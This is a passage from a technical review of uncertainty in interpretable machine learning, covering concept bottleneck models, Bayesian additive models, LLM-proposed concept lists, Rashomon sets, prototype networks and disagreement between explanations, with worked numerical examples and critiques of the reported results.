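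Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the raw scores, or logits, of all the concepts. For CUB, this distribution has 112 means and a 112 by 112 covariance matrix, which can differ between photographs. The model draws a set of logits, converts them to probabilities, draws a 0 or 1 for each concept and passes these values to a linear layer that predicts the species. Using only 0s and 1s limits the concept leakage that finely graded scores allow.

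If a user corrects concept 1, the distribution for concept 2 follows from the standard formula for a normal distribution:

new mean of concept 2 = μ₂ + (Σ₂₁/Σ₁₁)(η₁′ − μ₁)

new variance of concept 2 = Σ₂₂ − Σ₂₁²/Σ₁₁

Here μ and Σ are the predicted means and covariances, and η₁′ is the corrected logit. The user states only that the colour is yellow, so the method must set η₁′. It uses the most favourable value inside a 99% confidence region, which for a single correction lies 2.58 standard deviations from the mean.

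Correcting one concept also gives information about any concept correlated with it. Suppose the logits for "yellow primary colour" and "yellow crown" both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the crown's mean logit is 0, a probability of 0.5. If a correction raises the primary colour's logit by 2.58 from its mean, the crown's mean logit rises by 0.6 × 2.58 ≈ 1.55, to a probability of 0.82, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.64.

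Before any corrections, this model identified 69.9% of CUB's birds, compared with 67.7% for a similar model without correlations. The expected calibration error of its concept scores was 1.9%, compared with 2.4% for the other model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes for which CLIP supplied the concept labels, the calibration errors were 2.2% and 4.9%. The model's accuracy also rose faster with each correction than that of rival methods, especially over the first few. An older design, which captures dependencies by predicting the concepts one after another, took 15 times as long to run on test data and matched or beat the new model only when users corrected nearly all the concepts.

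The step size is a practical choice that probability theory does not support. In the example, conditioning the normal distribution exactly on "present" would move the corrected logit by less than 1, and by very little if the model already expected the concept. The 99% rule always moves it by 2.58, so confirming a concept with a score of 0.95 shifts the crown's score as much as overturning a score of 0.05. The remaining scores after a correction may well be too extreme. The reported calibration errors cannot be used to check this because they were measured before any corrections.

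### Intervals from several predictors

ProbCBM and the stochastic model each rely on a single trained network, so neither can show whether another network would have predicted differently. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, a method that works on text and uses several concept predictors. One of the paper's examples is a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A score of 0.6 for good service could mean that the model was trained on few hedged sentences, or that readers would disagree about this one.

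A pretrained language encoder, whose parameters stay fixed, turns the review into a list of numbers. Five small predictors, called heads, each use this list to give every concept a probability. Mukherjee and colleagues give the heads different sizes and training settings so that they don't all learn the same function. For each concept, CREDENCE then reports

- an interval from the lowest to the highest of the five probabilities,
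- their variance, as the epistemic uncertainty,
- the output of a separate head, trained to predict whether human annotators disagreed or could not tell, as the aleatoric uncertainty.

The intervals carry over to the label through a linear layer. To find the lowest possible logit, one takes the bottom of the interval for each concept with a positive weight and the top for each concept with a negative weight. The highest logit uses the opposite ends. With weights of 2 and −1, no bias, and intervals of 0.6–0.8 and 0.2–0.5, the bounds are

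lowest logit = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7

highest logit = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.4

For a choice between two labels, these logits correspond to probabilities of 0.67 and 0.80.

These bounds are the tightest possible if each concept can take any value in its interval regardless of the other. But each head produces both probabilities together. Suppose there are only two heads, one giving 0.8 and 0.5 and the other 0.6 and 0.2. Their logits are 1.1 and 1.0, a difference of 0.1, but the bounds on the logit are 0.7 apart. Ignoring correlations makes the bounds conservative, and with dozens of concepts they could become too wide to be useful.

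The table compares ProbCBM with the version of CREDENCE built on RoBERTa, a language encoder with 125 million parameters. CEBaB contains restaurant reviews with four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise). HateXplain covers toxic posts, GoEmotions covers emotions, and SST-2 contains short texts that are either positive or negative. The correlations compare rankings, and 1 would mean perfect agreement.

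| Dataset | Accuracy, CREDENCE / ProbCBM | Epistemic uncertainty and label errors | Aleatoric uncertainty and annotator disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 71.6% / 70.6% | 0.287 / 0.156 | 0.785 / 0.341 |
| HateXplain | 74.8% / 73.6% | 0.267 / 0.171 | 0.445 / 0.258 |
| GoEmotions | 48.7% / 47.2% | 0.071 / 0.048 | 0.198 / 0.108 |
| SST-2 | 90.4% / 90.5% | 0.342 / 0.252 | no disagreement labels |

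A correlation of 0.287 is modest. At CREDENCE's error rate on CEBaB, it means a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher epistemic uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for ProbCBM and 50% by chance. These are errors in the final label, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether the heads disagree about the concepts the model gets wrong.

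The large gap in the last column comes mainly from extra training labels. CREDENCE's ambiguity head was trained on records of annotators' doubts, which ProbCBM did not have. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed that head and used disagreement between the other heads instead, the correlation on CEBaB fell from 0.785 to 0.356, about the same as ProbCBM's. A version that estimated noise without annotators' doubts reached 0.523. Developers who want to predict where people will be unsure should therefore record where people are unsure. On CEBaB, though, doubt is measured as the share of annotators who answered "unknown", which is 75% for noise level. Many reviews don't mention noise, so a high share of "unknown" answers can occur even when annotators agree.

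### What the heads have in common

All five heads receive the same list of numbers from a fixed encoder. If the encoder produces identical lists for two reviews, each head must give both the same output, even if one review is sincere and the other sarcastic. Disagreement among the heads can show uncertainty about how to use the encoder's output, but not what information the encoder left out. The heads may also agree because they all respond to the same misleading cue.

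Mukherjee and colleagues sorted the CEBaB reviews into four groups by whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were each above or below their medians. They recommend automating the decision when both are low, yet 21.2% of the predictions in that group were wrong. The heads must have agreed on most of these errors, because the group includes only reviews on which they disagreed little. One cause of the errors was negation, such as reading "not bad" as negative. The most accurate group, at 85.7%, had low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty. Mukherjee and colleagues would still send those reviews to people, because readers may legitimately disagree about them.

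The intervals have no guaranteed coverage either. If the heads were interchangeable, a sixth head would fall outside the range of the first five one time in three. Even an interval that contained nearly every possible head could miss the true frequency, because all the heads can be wrong in the same direction. An interval's width also depends on how many heads the developer chooses. On CEBaB, the average width grew from 0.078 with three heads to 0.112 with five and 0.195 with twenty, although the training data stayed the same. The reported width for a single head is 0.034, which is puzzling because the range of one number should be zero.

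High variance in CREDENCE is still a useful warning sign, but low variance is weaker evidence because it shows only that five predictors gave similar answers from the same input.

### Choosing which concept to correct

A person with time to correct only a few concepts can use uncertainty to decide where to begin. Kim and colleagues sorted CUB's 112 concepts into 28 groups, such as all the wing colours, and replaced ProbCBM's predictions with the dataset's labels one group at a time. Accuracy rose from roughly 70% to 100%, and rose faster when they began with the most uncertain groups than when they chose groups at random.

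The 100% accuracy is weak evidence of what people could achieve by looking at the photographs, because with species-level labels a fully corrected list almost identifies the species. The faster rise in accuracy is better evidence for the uncertainty measure, because both correction orders used the same labels.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues used a simpler rule, always correcting the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5. This rule needs no volume or interval, and on CUB it did much better than random order. Penaloza and colleagues found that models trained with their method gained more from corrections in this order on CUB than ProbCBM did using its covariance. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, ProbCBM overtook them after about eight corrections. Ordering corrections therefore doesn't require separating ambiguity from ignorance, although a better measure might still improve the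 order.

Uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide which concept to check first, because some concepts hardly affect the label. If a linear layer gives a concept the weight w and its score p is calibrated, learning whether the concept is present changes the logit by 2p(1 − p)|w| on average. That change is 0.05 for a concept with a score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, but 0.96 for one with a score of 0.8 and a weight of 3. Checking the concept whose score is closest to 0.5 would therefore mean starting with the one that has less effect on the logit.

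Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, propose ordering corrections by their estimated gain. Their model stores a list of expected concepts for each class and uses the distance between a concept's score and its expected value as that concept's uncertainty. This distance measures mismatch with the expected value more than doubt about whether the concept is present. An expected concept with a score of 0 gets the maximum uncertainty, 1, even if it is plainly absent.

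Mukherjee and colleagues used CREDENCE to compare the two kinds of uncertainty as guides to which concepts to correct. They replaced the five most uncertain concepts in each text with their true values. On SST-2, accuracy rose by 19.1 percentage points when they chose concepts by aleatoric uncertainty and by 2.1 points when they used epistemic uncertainty. On CEBaB, the gains were 18.7 and 6.4 points. They conclude that people disagree most about the concepts that matter most, and recommend correcting those first. They did not run this comparison with ProbCBM.

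The numbers do not support such a firm conclusion. CEBaB has only four concepts, so replacing five is impossible. Replacing all four would produce the same gain in either order. The CEBaB result also comes from a single run. On SST-2, the models in the main comparison were already about 90% accurate and could not have gained 19 points, so the experiment must have used a weaker model or a different measure.

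In the experiment, the dataset supplied the true value of each ambiguous concept, but a person who reads the same ambiguous review or looks at the same hidden leg may be unable to supply it. People can help most when the evidence is clear but the model has handled it badly, and epistemic uncertainty ought to be high in those cases.

### Corrections from people who are unsure

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the person making the correction is unsure. Each of 89 online workers annotated all 28 concept groups for two bird photographs, which gave 4,984 annotations. The workers selected every plausible answer and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. For beak shape, someone might give 70% to "dagger" and 30% to "pointed". The resulting dataset is called CUB-S.

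Collins and colleagues compared workers' answers with species-level averages of the original annotations and found that most workers were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The overall result makes calibration look somewhat better than it was, because it includes many easy zeros for rare colours such as purple. The workers also tended to be too extreme. Answers they rated as unlikely were right more often than they stated, and answers they rated as very likely were right less often. The two most common responses were 0 and 100, perhaps partly because workers wanted to avoid the effort of dragging a bar for every colour.

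Existing concept models handled uncertain answers badly. In simulations with handwritten digits and chest x-rays, even small amounts of uncertainty sharply reduced the benefit of corrections for models trained only on concept labels of 0 or 1. With the real answers in CUB-S, some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, while others changed a right prediction to a wrong one. Training on uncertain concept labels recovered part of the lost benefit, even when the level of uncertainty differed between training and use. Too much uncertainty in the training labels made the models worse.

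The usual rule for corrections causes part of the problem because it replaces the model's score with the person's. Suppose the model assigns "red head" a probability of 0.8 and a person assigns it 0.7. If both are calibrated, their errors are independent and half of all birds have red heads, the combined odds are 4 × 7/3 ≈ 9.3, a probability of 0.90. Replacing the score gives 0.7 instead, which is lower than the model's original score even though the person also thought the bird probably had a red head.

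The original CUB workers marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", so a researcher also has to decide what probability "probably" stands for. Collins and colleagues found that this choice could greatly change how much corrections helped, as could the choice of which answers the doubt applies to. A worker who thinks a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may still be certain that it is not rounded, and spreading the doubt over every shape made the corrections much less useful.

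These words still carry information that most models discard. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave three language models lists of the attributes that CUB workers had recorded and asked the models to choose among seven to nine species. Adding the workers' certainty ratings to the same lists raised macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every species equal weight, by 2.0 to 7.8 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and number of species. Models that were also given the photograph gained at most 2.1 points.

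In a similar test with photographs of scenes, another network scored how well each attribute matched the picture. When Chatterjee and colleagues attached these scores to the wrong attributes, results were 14 to 20 points worse, so the language models were using the link between each attribute and its score. The source's certainty also helped predict whether the final answer was right, but it did not correlate with the entropy of the language model's own answer. A system that reported only this entropy would leave out the doubts the annotators had expressed.

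## Uncertainty about which concepts or which model the data support

Even if a model detected every concept perfectly, its explanation for a prediction could still be uncertain, because the model must learn from data which concepts predict the label and how strongly, and several answers may fit the data about equally well. Some researchers represent this uncertainty with a posterior distribution over the candidate explanations. Others collect every model that fits nearly as well as the best one, without weighing them against each other.

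### Bands around the curves of an additive model

In an additive model, the list of inputs is fixed and the explanation is a set of curves. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care might calculate

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(temperature) + f₂(heart rate) + …

In a neural additive model, each input has its own curve, computed by a small neural network. If the model predicts patients' risk, a doctor can read from the heart-rate curve how much a heart rate of 110 adds to a patient's risk. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, put a band around each curve to show how closely the data determine it.

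They give the parameters of each network a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After training, they approximate the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters. For one curve, its covariance matrix is

C = (Σ p(1 − p) JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹

The sum runs over the training patients. For each patient, p is the predicted probability of death, and J lists how fast the curve's height at that patient's measurement changes with each parameter. The variance of the curve at a new measurement is JCJᵀ, with J computed at that measurement. The band is therefore narrow where there are many similar patients and wide where there are few. For example, the risk rises steadily with the anion gap, a blood measurement related to acidity, but the curve becomes uncertain above 20 mEq/L because few patients have such values.

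The variances of the curves add up to the variance of the total, so a doctor can also see which measurement makes a prediction uncertain. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for the contribution of temperature and 0.4 for that of heart rate, the total has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and heart rate accounts for 64% of the variance.

On 2,231 test patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, the Bayesian model gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 79.6% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The figure was 77.6% for the ordinary neural additive model and 80.6% for LightGBM, a strong method without the additive restriction. The Bayesian model's predicted risks were also better calibrated than the ordinary model's. These scores do not test the uncertainty bands. The most direct check of the bands used a synthetic dataset with known curves,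 on which the model recovered the true shapes and left an irrelevant input flat. An ensemble would not be a safe substitute, because Bouchiat and colleagues found that with two common network designs its members tended to learn nearly identical curves.

The bands can mislead when two measurements carry the same information. Low bicarbonate in the blood is a known sign of danger, but the model used the anion gap instead, which is calculated partly from bicarbonate, and its bicarbonate curve was flat. Training adjusts λ for each curve, and a large λ holds a curve at zero with almost no band around it. A doctor who saw only this model's flat curve could easily conclude that bicarbonate does not matter. When Bouchiat and colleagues removed the anion gap and retrained the model, the bicarbonate curve showed risk rising as bicarbonate fell below about 20 mEq/L.

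Bouchiat and colleagues use an example with two unknown numbers, b₁ and b₂, to explain why they treat the curves as independent. The data show that the numbers sum to 20, with a standard error of 1, and each number has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100. In the joint posterior, each has a mean of about 10 and a standard deviation of about 7. Their correlation is −0.99, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. The standard deviation is only 1 if each number's uncertainty is calculated with the other held fixed, which is the kind of calculation used for the bands.

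The reason for this choice is that moving one curve up and another down by the same constant changes no prediction and gives a doctor no information, so it should not widen the bands. But in the bicarbonate example, a whole rise in risk moved from one curve to the other, not just a constant. Bouchiat and colleagues accept that the true posterior may contain strong dependencies, and suggest adding a joint curve for strongly dependent pairs of measurements. A joint curve can improve the fit, but it does not show the doctor that either measurement alone could have accounted for the rise in risk.

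### A posterior over lists of concepts

For photographs and text, developers must first decide which concepts the model may use, and their list may omit important ones. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) treats the list as unknown. Its method, BC-LLM, produces a collection of short concept lists, each with its own logistic regression that predicts the label from the concepts. The share of lists that contain a concept estimates the posterior probability that the concept belongs in the model.

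A large language model first describes each example in short phrases, which BC-LLM uses to draw up an initial list. The method then repeats four steps:

1. It drops one concept from the list and picks a random half of the training data.
2. It finds the phrases that best predict the labels in that half, given the remaining concepts, and the language model uses them to propose replacements, phrased as yes-or-no questions.
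3. The language model answers the new questions for every example.
4. BC-LLM accepts or rejects a replacement according to how well the new list predicts the labels in the other half.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

min{1, p(y₂ | y₁, new list) / p(y₂ | y₁, old list)}

Here y₁ is the set of labels in the half that the language model used, and y₂ is the set of remaining labels. Each probability is an average over the regression weights that are plausible given y₁. A new list always replaces the old one if it predicts y₂ better, and sometimes replaces it even if it predicts y₂ worse. If y₂ contains 500 labels and the new list gives each one a 1% lower probability than the old list, the chance of acceptance is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the difference is only 0.1%, the chance is 61%, so two nearly equivalent lists keep replacing each other and both appear in the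 results.

The ratio follows from the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to sample from a posterior. The rule multiplies the ratio of the two lists' posterior probabilities by a correction for how likely the language model is to propose each concept. Feng and colleagues assume that it proposes concepts in proportion to their posterior probability given y₁. The terms for y₁ then cancel, and the ratio depends only on how well each list predicts y₂. If the language model were given no labels, it would propose many irrelevant concepts, but if it were given all of them, the ratio would always be 1 and nothing would correct its mistakes. In practice, BC-LLM requests ten candidates at a time, picks one with a probability that depends on how well it predicts y₂, and adjusts the acceptance formula to account for this selection.

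Language models are not consistent enough to satisfy the assumption about proposals exactly, so Feng and colleagues prove a separate result that does not need it. As the number of training examples grows, the distribution that the procedure settles into gives a probability approaching 1 to the list with the highest expected log-probability of the label. The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that one list (in any order) beats every other by a fixed margin, that the language model always has some minimum chance of proposing a missing concept from that list, and that the number of possible concepts does not grow too fast with the data.

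This is a useful safeguard against a poor language model, but it does not establish whether a concept given a probability of 0.6 from 1,000 examples belongs in the best list 60% of the time. The theorem also excludes exact ties, such as the earlier one between red heads and barred backs, where a good posterior should stay split between the concepts.

### Birds, simulated outcomes and a hospital

Feng and colleagues split CUB into 37 families and trained a separate model to distinguish the species in each. They did not tell the language model, GPT-4o-mini, that the labels were species. The Brier score in the table is the squared error of the label probabilities, so lower is better.

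| Model | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 0.428 |
| Image network with a retrained last layer | 66.4% | 0.457 |
| Concept model with CUB's 312 human annotations | 65.8% | 0.499 |
| Concept model with concepts proposed once | 64.0% | 0.452 |

The differences are modest, and the 95% interval for BC-LLM's accuracy runs from 61.4% to 74.7%. Still, matching the image network with a handful of yes-or-no concepts is impressive. The Brier score tests the species probabilities, not the probabilities of the concepts.

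A simulation comes closer to testing those. Feng and colleagues used real clinical notes but generated an artificial outcome from five facts about each patient, such as smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true concepts, and it recovered more of them than competing methods did. With 800, its lists still differed in how they worded the smoking concept, which is reasonable because the wordings fit the notes almost equally well. However, each true concept multiplied or divided the odds of the outcome by at least e⁴ ≈ 55, far more than one would expect of most medical risk factors.

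A hospital's data science team already had a model that predicted whether heart-failure patients would be readmitted, using laboratory results and other tabular data. Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to add four concepts from the discharge notes, training on 1,000 patients and testing on 500. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, rose from 0.60 to 0.64. The 95% interval for the new value was 0.58 to 0.70, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Four clinicians, who did not know which method had produced which concept, rated the relevance of BC-LLM's concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for the other methods' concepts and the original model's main features.

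The explanation is more informative than the single list of four concepts that an ordinary concept model would have produced, which would have left out the other concepts without indicating it. A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the sampled lists, a complex medical history in 59%, hypertension in 47% and uncontrolled diabetes in 41%.

The percentages are rough, however, because Feng and colleagues kept only the last 20 lists as samples. Even with 20 independent samples, a share near 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, and these samples are not independent, because each update changes at most one concept. A longer run would reduce this numerical error. Feng and colleagues suggest about ten passes through the list to measure uncertainty about the concepts, but the hospital study used five.

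### Every model that fits nearly as well

The alternative to a posterior is a Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given kind whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best one:

R(ε) = {f : loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + ε}

The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the set to find out how much a good model has to rely on a particular variable. They define a model's reliance on a variable as

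reliance = loss after scrambling the variable / ordinary loss

Scrambling gives each person someone else's value, so the variable no longer carries information about the outcome. A reliance of 1 means that the model does not need the variable, and a reliance of 2 means that the model's loss doubles without it. Fisher and colleagues call the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among the models in the set "model class reliance". Every good model of that kind needs the variable if the whole range lies well above 1, and none relies on it much if the range stays close to 1. For each of the two woodpecker models described earlier, scrambling the marking it uses raises its error rate from 1% to 50%. Reliance on red heads therefore ranges from 1, for the model that ignores them, to 50, for the model that uses them.

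Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that Rudin used to show how an approximation can mislead. They looked for the least and the most that a flexible model could rely on race and sex while still predicting COMPAS scores relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. Considering many models is safer than drawing a conclusion from one approximation, but it assumes that at least one of the models that predict well relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

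A separate range for each variable has the same weakness as the bands around an additive model. The ranges for red heads and barred backs both start at 1, which might suggest that a good model could ignore both markings. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps the information lost in these ranges by recording each model's reliance on all the variables together. The woodpecker models are then the points (50, 1) and (1, 50), which show that a good model needs one marking or the other.

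The set also depends on which data the researcher collected. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 observations 500 times and recomputed the set each time. Its size ranged from ten models to more than ten thousand. The models' reliance on one variable, where 0 means no reliance, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. Two researchers with different samples could therefore have disagreed about whether the variable was essential or dispensable. Such jumps are not surprising in a dataset this small, where a margin of one percentage point in accuracy allows a model only one more mistake than the best model.

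For each resample, Donnelly and colleagues calculate the share of models in the set whose reliance is below a given value, then average these shares across the resamples. If none of the ten models in one resample has a reliance below 0.3, and half of the ten thousand models in another do, the average share is 25%. Pooling all the models would give almost 50%, because the second resample has far more of them. Donnelly and colleagues prove that their estimate converges, and use the method to identify a gene, LINC00486, that nobody had previously studied in connection with the amount of HIV in patients.

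### Near-optimal prototype networks

For neural networks, nobody can list the whole Rashomon set. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, make the problem manageable by keeping a trained ProtoPNet's encoder and prototypes as they are and varying only the weights of its last layer. The loss is then a convex function of the weights w. Near the best weights w*, it is approximately

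loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The near-optimal weights form an ellipsoid around w*. ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and 200 bird species would require 400,000 weights, and H would have 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues therefore let each prototype count only towards its own species, which reduces H to four million entries.

The ellipsoid makes it easy to check whether a network can do without a prototype. Setting the weight of prototype j to zero and adjusting all the others as well as possible raises the loss by

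wⱼ*² / (2(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

If this is at most ε, the set contains a network that does not use the prototype. Suppose two prototypes each have a weight of 1 and a curvature of 1. If they respond to different things, so that the off-diagonal entries of H are 0, removing one raises the loss by 0.5. If they respond to nearly the same thing and those entries are 0.9, removing one raises the loss by only 0.095, and the other's weight grows to 1.9. If ε is 0.1, a user could remove a prototype only in the second case. Similarly, in a real network, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled after a user removed prototype 414, although the two looked fairly different.

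Donnelly and colleagues computed such sets for six encoders on each of three image datasets, each in less than 20 minutes. Removing a prototype took a few seconds at most, and the networks kept their accuracy when the researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes. In another test, they added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, and the network learned prototypes that responded to the squares. They asked 31 online participants to find and remove these prototypes. On average, each participant removed 81 prototypes, and accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. The computation took an average of 2.1 minutes, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier method that retrains the network.

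They also edited a network that classifies skin lesions. Ten of its 21 prototypes either duplicated another or focused on something other than the lesion. Removing nine of the ten changed accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method reported that no network in the set could perform well without the tenth, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The warning was correct, but it gives a doctor no reason to accept a prototype that seems to focus on the wrong part of the image. The prototype may be necessary because the photographs contain a misleading clue, or because this encoder and these prototypes offer no better alternative.

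Every network in the set computes the same similarity between a new woodpecker's head and a stored one, and only the weight on that similarity differs. Retraining the encoder could change both, so the variation within the set is a lower bound on how much explanations could vary.

### Equally accurate models with contradictory reasons

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured how often people would notice such differences. They used three datasets on missed credit payments, serious debt problems and car insurance claims. For each, they trained 100 models that differed only in the random seed. They also collected the best 36 of 1,224 models with various designs and settings. They explained the predictions for 1,000 people with Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. They used the same random samples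 for every model, so identical models would have received identical explanations, and all the variation comes from the models.

The table shows the chance that two models from the same group give different or contradictory explanations for the same person. Two explanations are "different" if they do not have the same set of three most important features with the same signs. They are "contradictory" if a feature in the top three of either explanation raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other.

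| Dataset | Seeds differ: different / contradictory | Designs differ too: different / contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51.1% / 2.3% | 79.4% / 36.5% |
| Serious debt problems | 35.6% / 2.4% | 59.9% / 11.1% |
| Insurance claims | 43.4% / 0.2% | 76.6% / 13.0% |

A customer who asks why a bank refused them credit could get a different set of main reasons depending on a random seed. Outright contradictions between explanations were rare when only the seed varied, but common when the model designs varied too.

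The problem also affects interpretable models, even though Shapley values are post-hoc explanations. In a linear model with inputs centred on zero, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its value, which an interpretable model would also display. Brunet and colleagues show that the weights of near-optimal linear models vary more when features are correlated. For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and without regularisation, each weight can move by up to √(ε/(1 − ρ²)) in either direction. At a correlation of 0.98, each weight can move five times as far as it could with no correlation, so it can easily change sign.

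Epistemic uncertainty about the prediction was a poor warning that explanations would disagree. It was close to useless on two of the datasets, where its rank correlation with agreement between explanations lay between −0.17 and 0.23. On the third, the correlation was between −0.34 and −0.58. Cases like the constructed woodpecker example therefore also occur in real data.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining models to make explanations more consistent. This makes sense if the bank also uses the combined model to make its decisions. Otherwise, the averaged explanation may not describe any model. For example, averaging the two woodpecker models' explanations would give each marking half the credit, though neither model divides it that way.

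### Weighing models or only listing them

A posterior and a Rashomon set can have the same shape but support different conclusions. Suppose the loss is the average negative log-probability of the label over n training examples, and the regularisation corresponds to the prior. The ellipsoid for the prototype network lets weight j move by √(2ε(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) in either direction. The normal approximation to the posterior uses the same matrix and gives that weight a standard deviation of √((H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ/n). The Rashomon range therefore extends √(2εn) standard deviations to each side. With ε = 0.01 and 200 examples, that is 2 standard deviations, about a 95% interval. With 20,000 examples it is 20 standard deviations, because the posterior is ten times narrower while the set is the same size.

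A posterior is better than a Rashomon set for learning which concepts predict the label. Researchers can compare, average and update its probabilities, and it becomes more concentrated as evidence accumulates. A hospital deciding which of ten possible risk factors to study next can start with the most probable. A Rashomon set cannot support this decision because it does not rank its models, so a barely admissible model counts as much as the best one.

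But a posterior can put nearly all its probability on one model even when a rival predicts almost as well. If one model gives each of 20,000 labels a probability 0.1% higher than its rival, the evidence favours it by about e²⁰, or 500 million to one. A customer who was refused credit might still reasonably object that a model that predicts almost as well would have given a different reason. The calculation also treats the examples as independent, so ten photographs of one woodpecker count as ten separate pieces of evidence, and it compares only the models that the developer included.

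The Rashomon set addresses the customer's objection because one near-optimal model with a different reason shows that the stated reason was not the only one available, without requiring agreement on a prior. If every model in the set uses a certain variable, so does any model drawn from it, whatever probabilities we assign to the models. *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this field, also distinguishes multiplicity (the existence of many good models) from uncertainty and gives guidance on when to use each.

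Using the set still requires choices that affect the result. A larger ε always gives wider ranges, and there is rarely a principled way to choose its value. A single odd model can also stretch a range. Averaging over the set, as the Rashomon Importance Distribution does, reduces the influence of odd models but reintroduces an implicit prior. Within each resample, every decision tree in the set has equal weight, and for models with continuous parameters, the weight is volume in parameter space. If a table lists age in both years and months, trees that use age may count twice. A researcher who wants probabilities would do better to choose the prior explicitly.

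Neither approach guarantees that the explanations it reports include the true model's explanation. Marx et al. (2022), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct sets of explanations that do have this guarantee. A later section covers these sets with the conformal methods.

### When two explanations count as the same

Any measure of disagreement needs a rule for deciding when two explanations are the same. In the credit card data, models that differed only in their seeds disagreed 51.1% of the time under one rule and 2.3% under another. Neither figure is wrong, but either is of little use unless it is reported with its rule.

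Concepts with similar meanings make this uncertainty harder to measure. If BC-LLM's lists were evenly divided between four wordings of "the patient smokes", the uncertainty would be 2 bits if the wordings were counted separately and 0 bits if they were counted as one concept. In the hospital study, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of lists and "substance dependence" in 6%. Treated as one concept, they would have a probability between 76% and 82%, depending on how often both appeared in the same list.

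To score their simulation, Feng and colleagues counted two concepts as a match if the language model's answers to them had a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. This also matches opposites, such as "smokes" and "does not smoke", which carry the same information. They checked the matches by hand and found that the concepts were always closely related. As a general rule, however, this does not sort concepts into clear groups, because A can match B and B can match C even when A and C have a correlation of −0.28, which is too weak to match. It can also merge concepts that merely occur together. Red heads and barred backs had a correlation of 0.96 in the woodpecker example, so anyone using the rule would treat the two models' reasons as identical and report no uncertainty. That would be harmless for predicting more birds like those, but it would hide which concept each model uses, which a reader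 needs to know to predict what a model will do with a red-headed bird that has a plain back.

Prototypes have no names, and their order is arbitrary. Ten prototypes for one species can appear in 10! ≈ 3.6 million orders without changing the predictions, so prototypes from two networks must be matched before they can be compared. Matching them by distance works only if both networks share an encoder. Two separately trained encoders may represent the same image feature with different numbers, so their prototypes have to be matched by which parts of the same photographs they respond to. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this problem because all the networks in their set share the same prototypes.

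Whether two runs of a sparse autoencoder agree can depend on the rule used to compare them. These networks rewrite the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, which researchers then try to name. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that in one large case, runs with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. A 2026 study found that the subspaces spanned by groups of features were reproducible. Both findings can be true, because different features can span the same subspace. If one run describes a plane with two perpendicular directions and another rotates them by 45 degrees, the closest pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, the runs share no features, even though they found the same plane. Reproducible subspaces are reassuring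 for a researcher who wants to know where the language model stores some kind of information. They help much less if the explanation consists of one feature and its name, because the next run may not contain that feature.

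## Uncertainty about what a concept or prototype means

A concept bottleneck model can give "striped wing" a score of 0.99 for a photograph that does not show the wing. The concept labels in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, describe species rather than individual photographs, so a detector can predict the wing label from the bird's head alone. The score usually agrees with the dataset's labels, but the name "striped wing" does not describe what the detector responds to.

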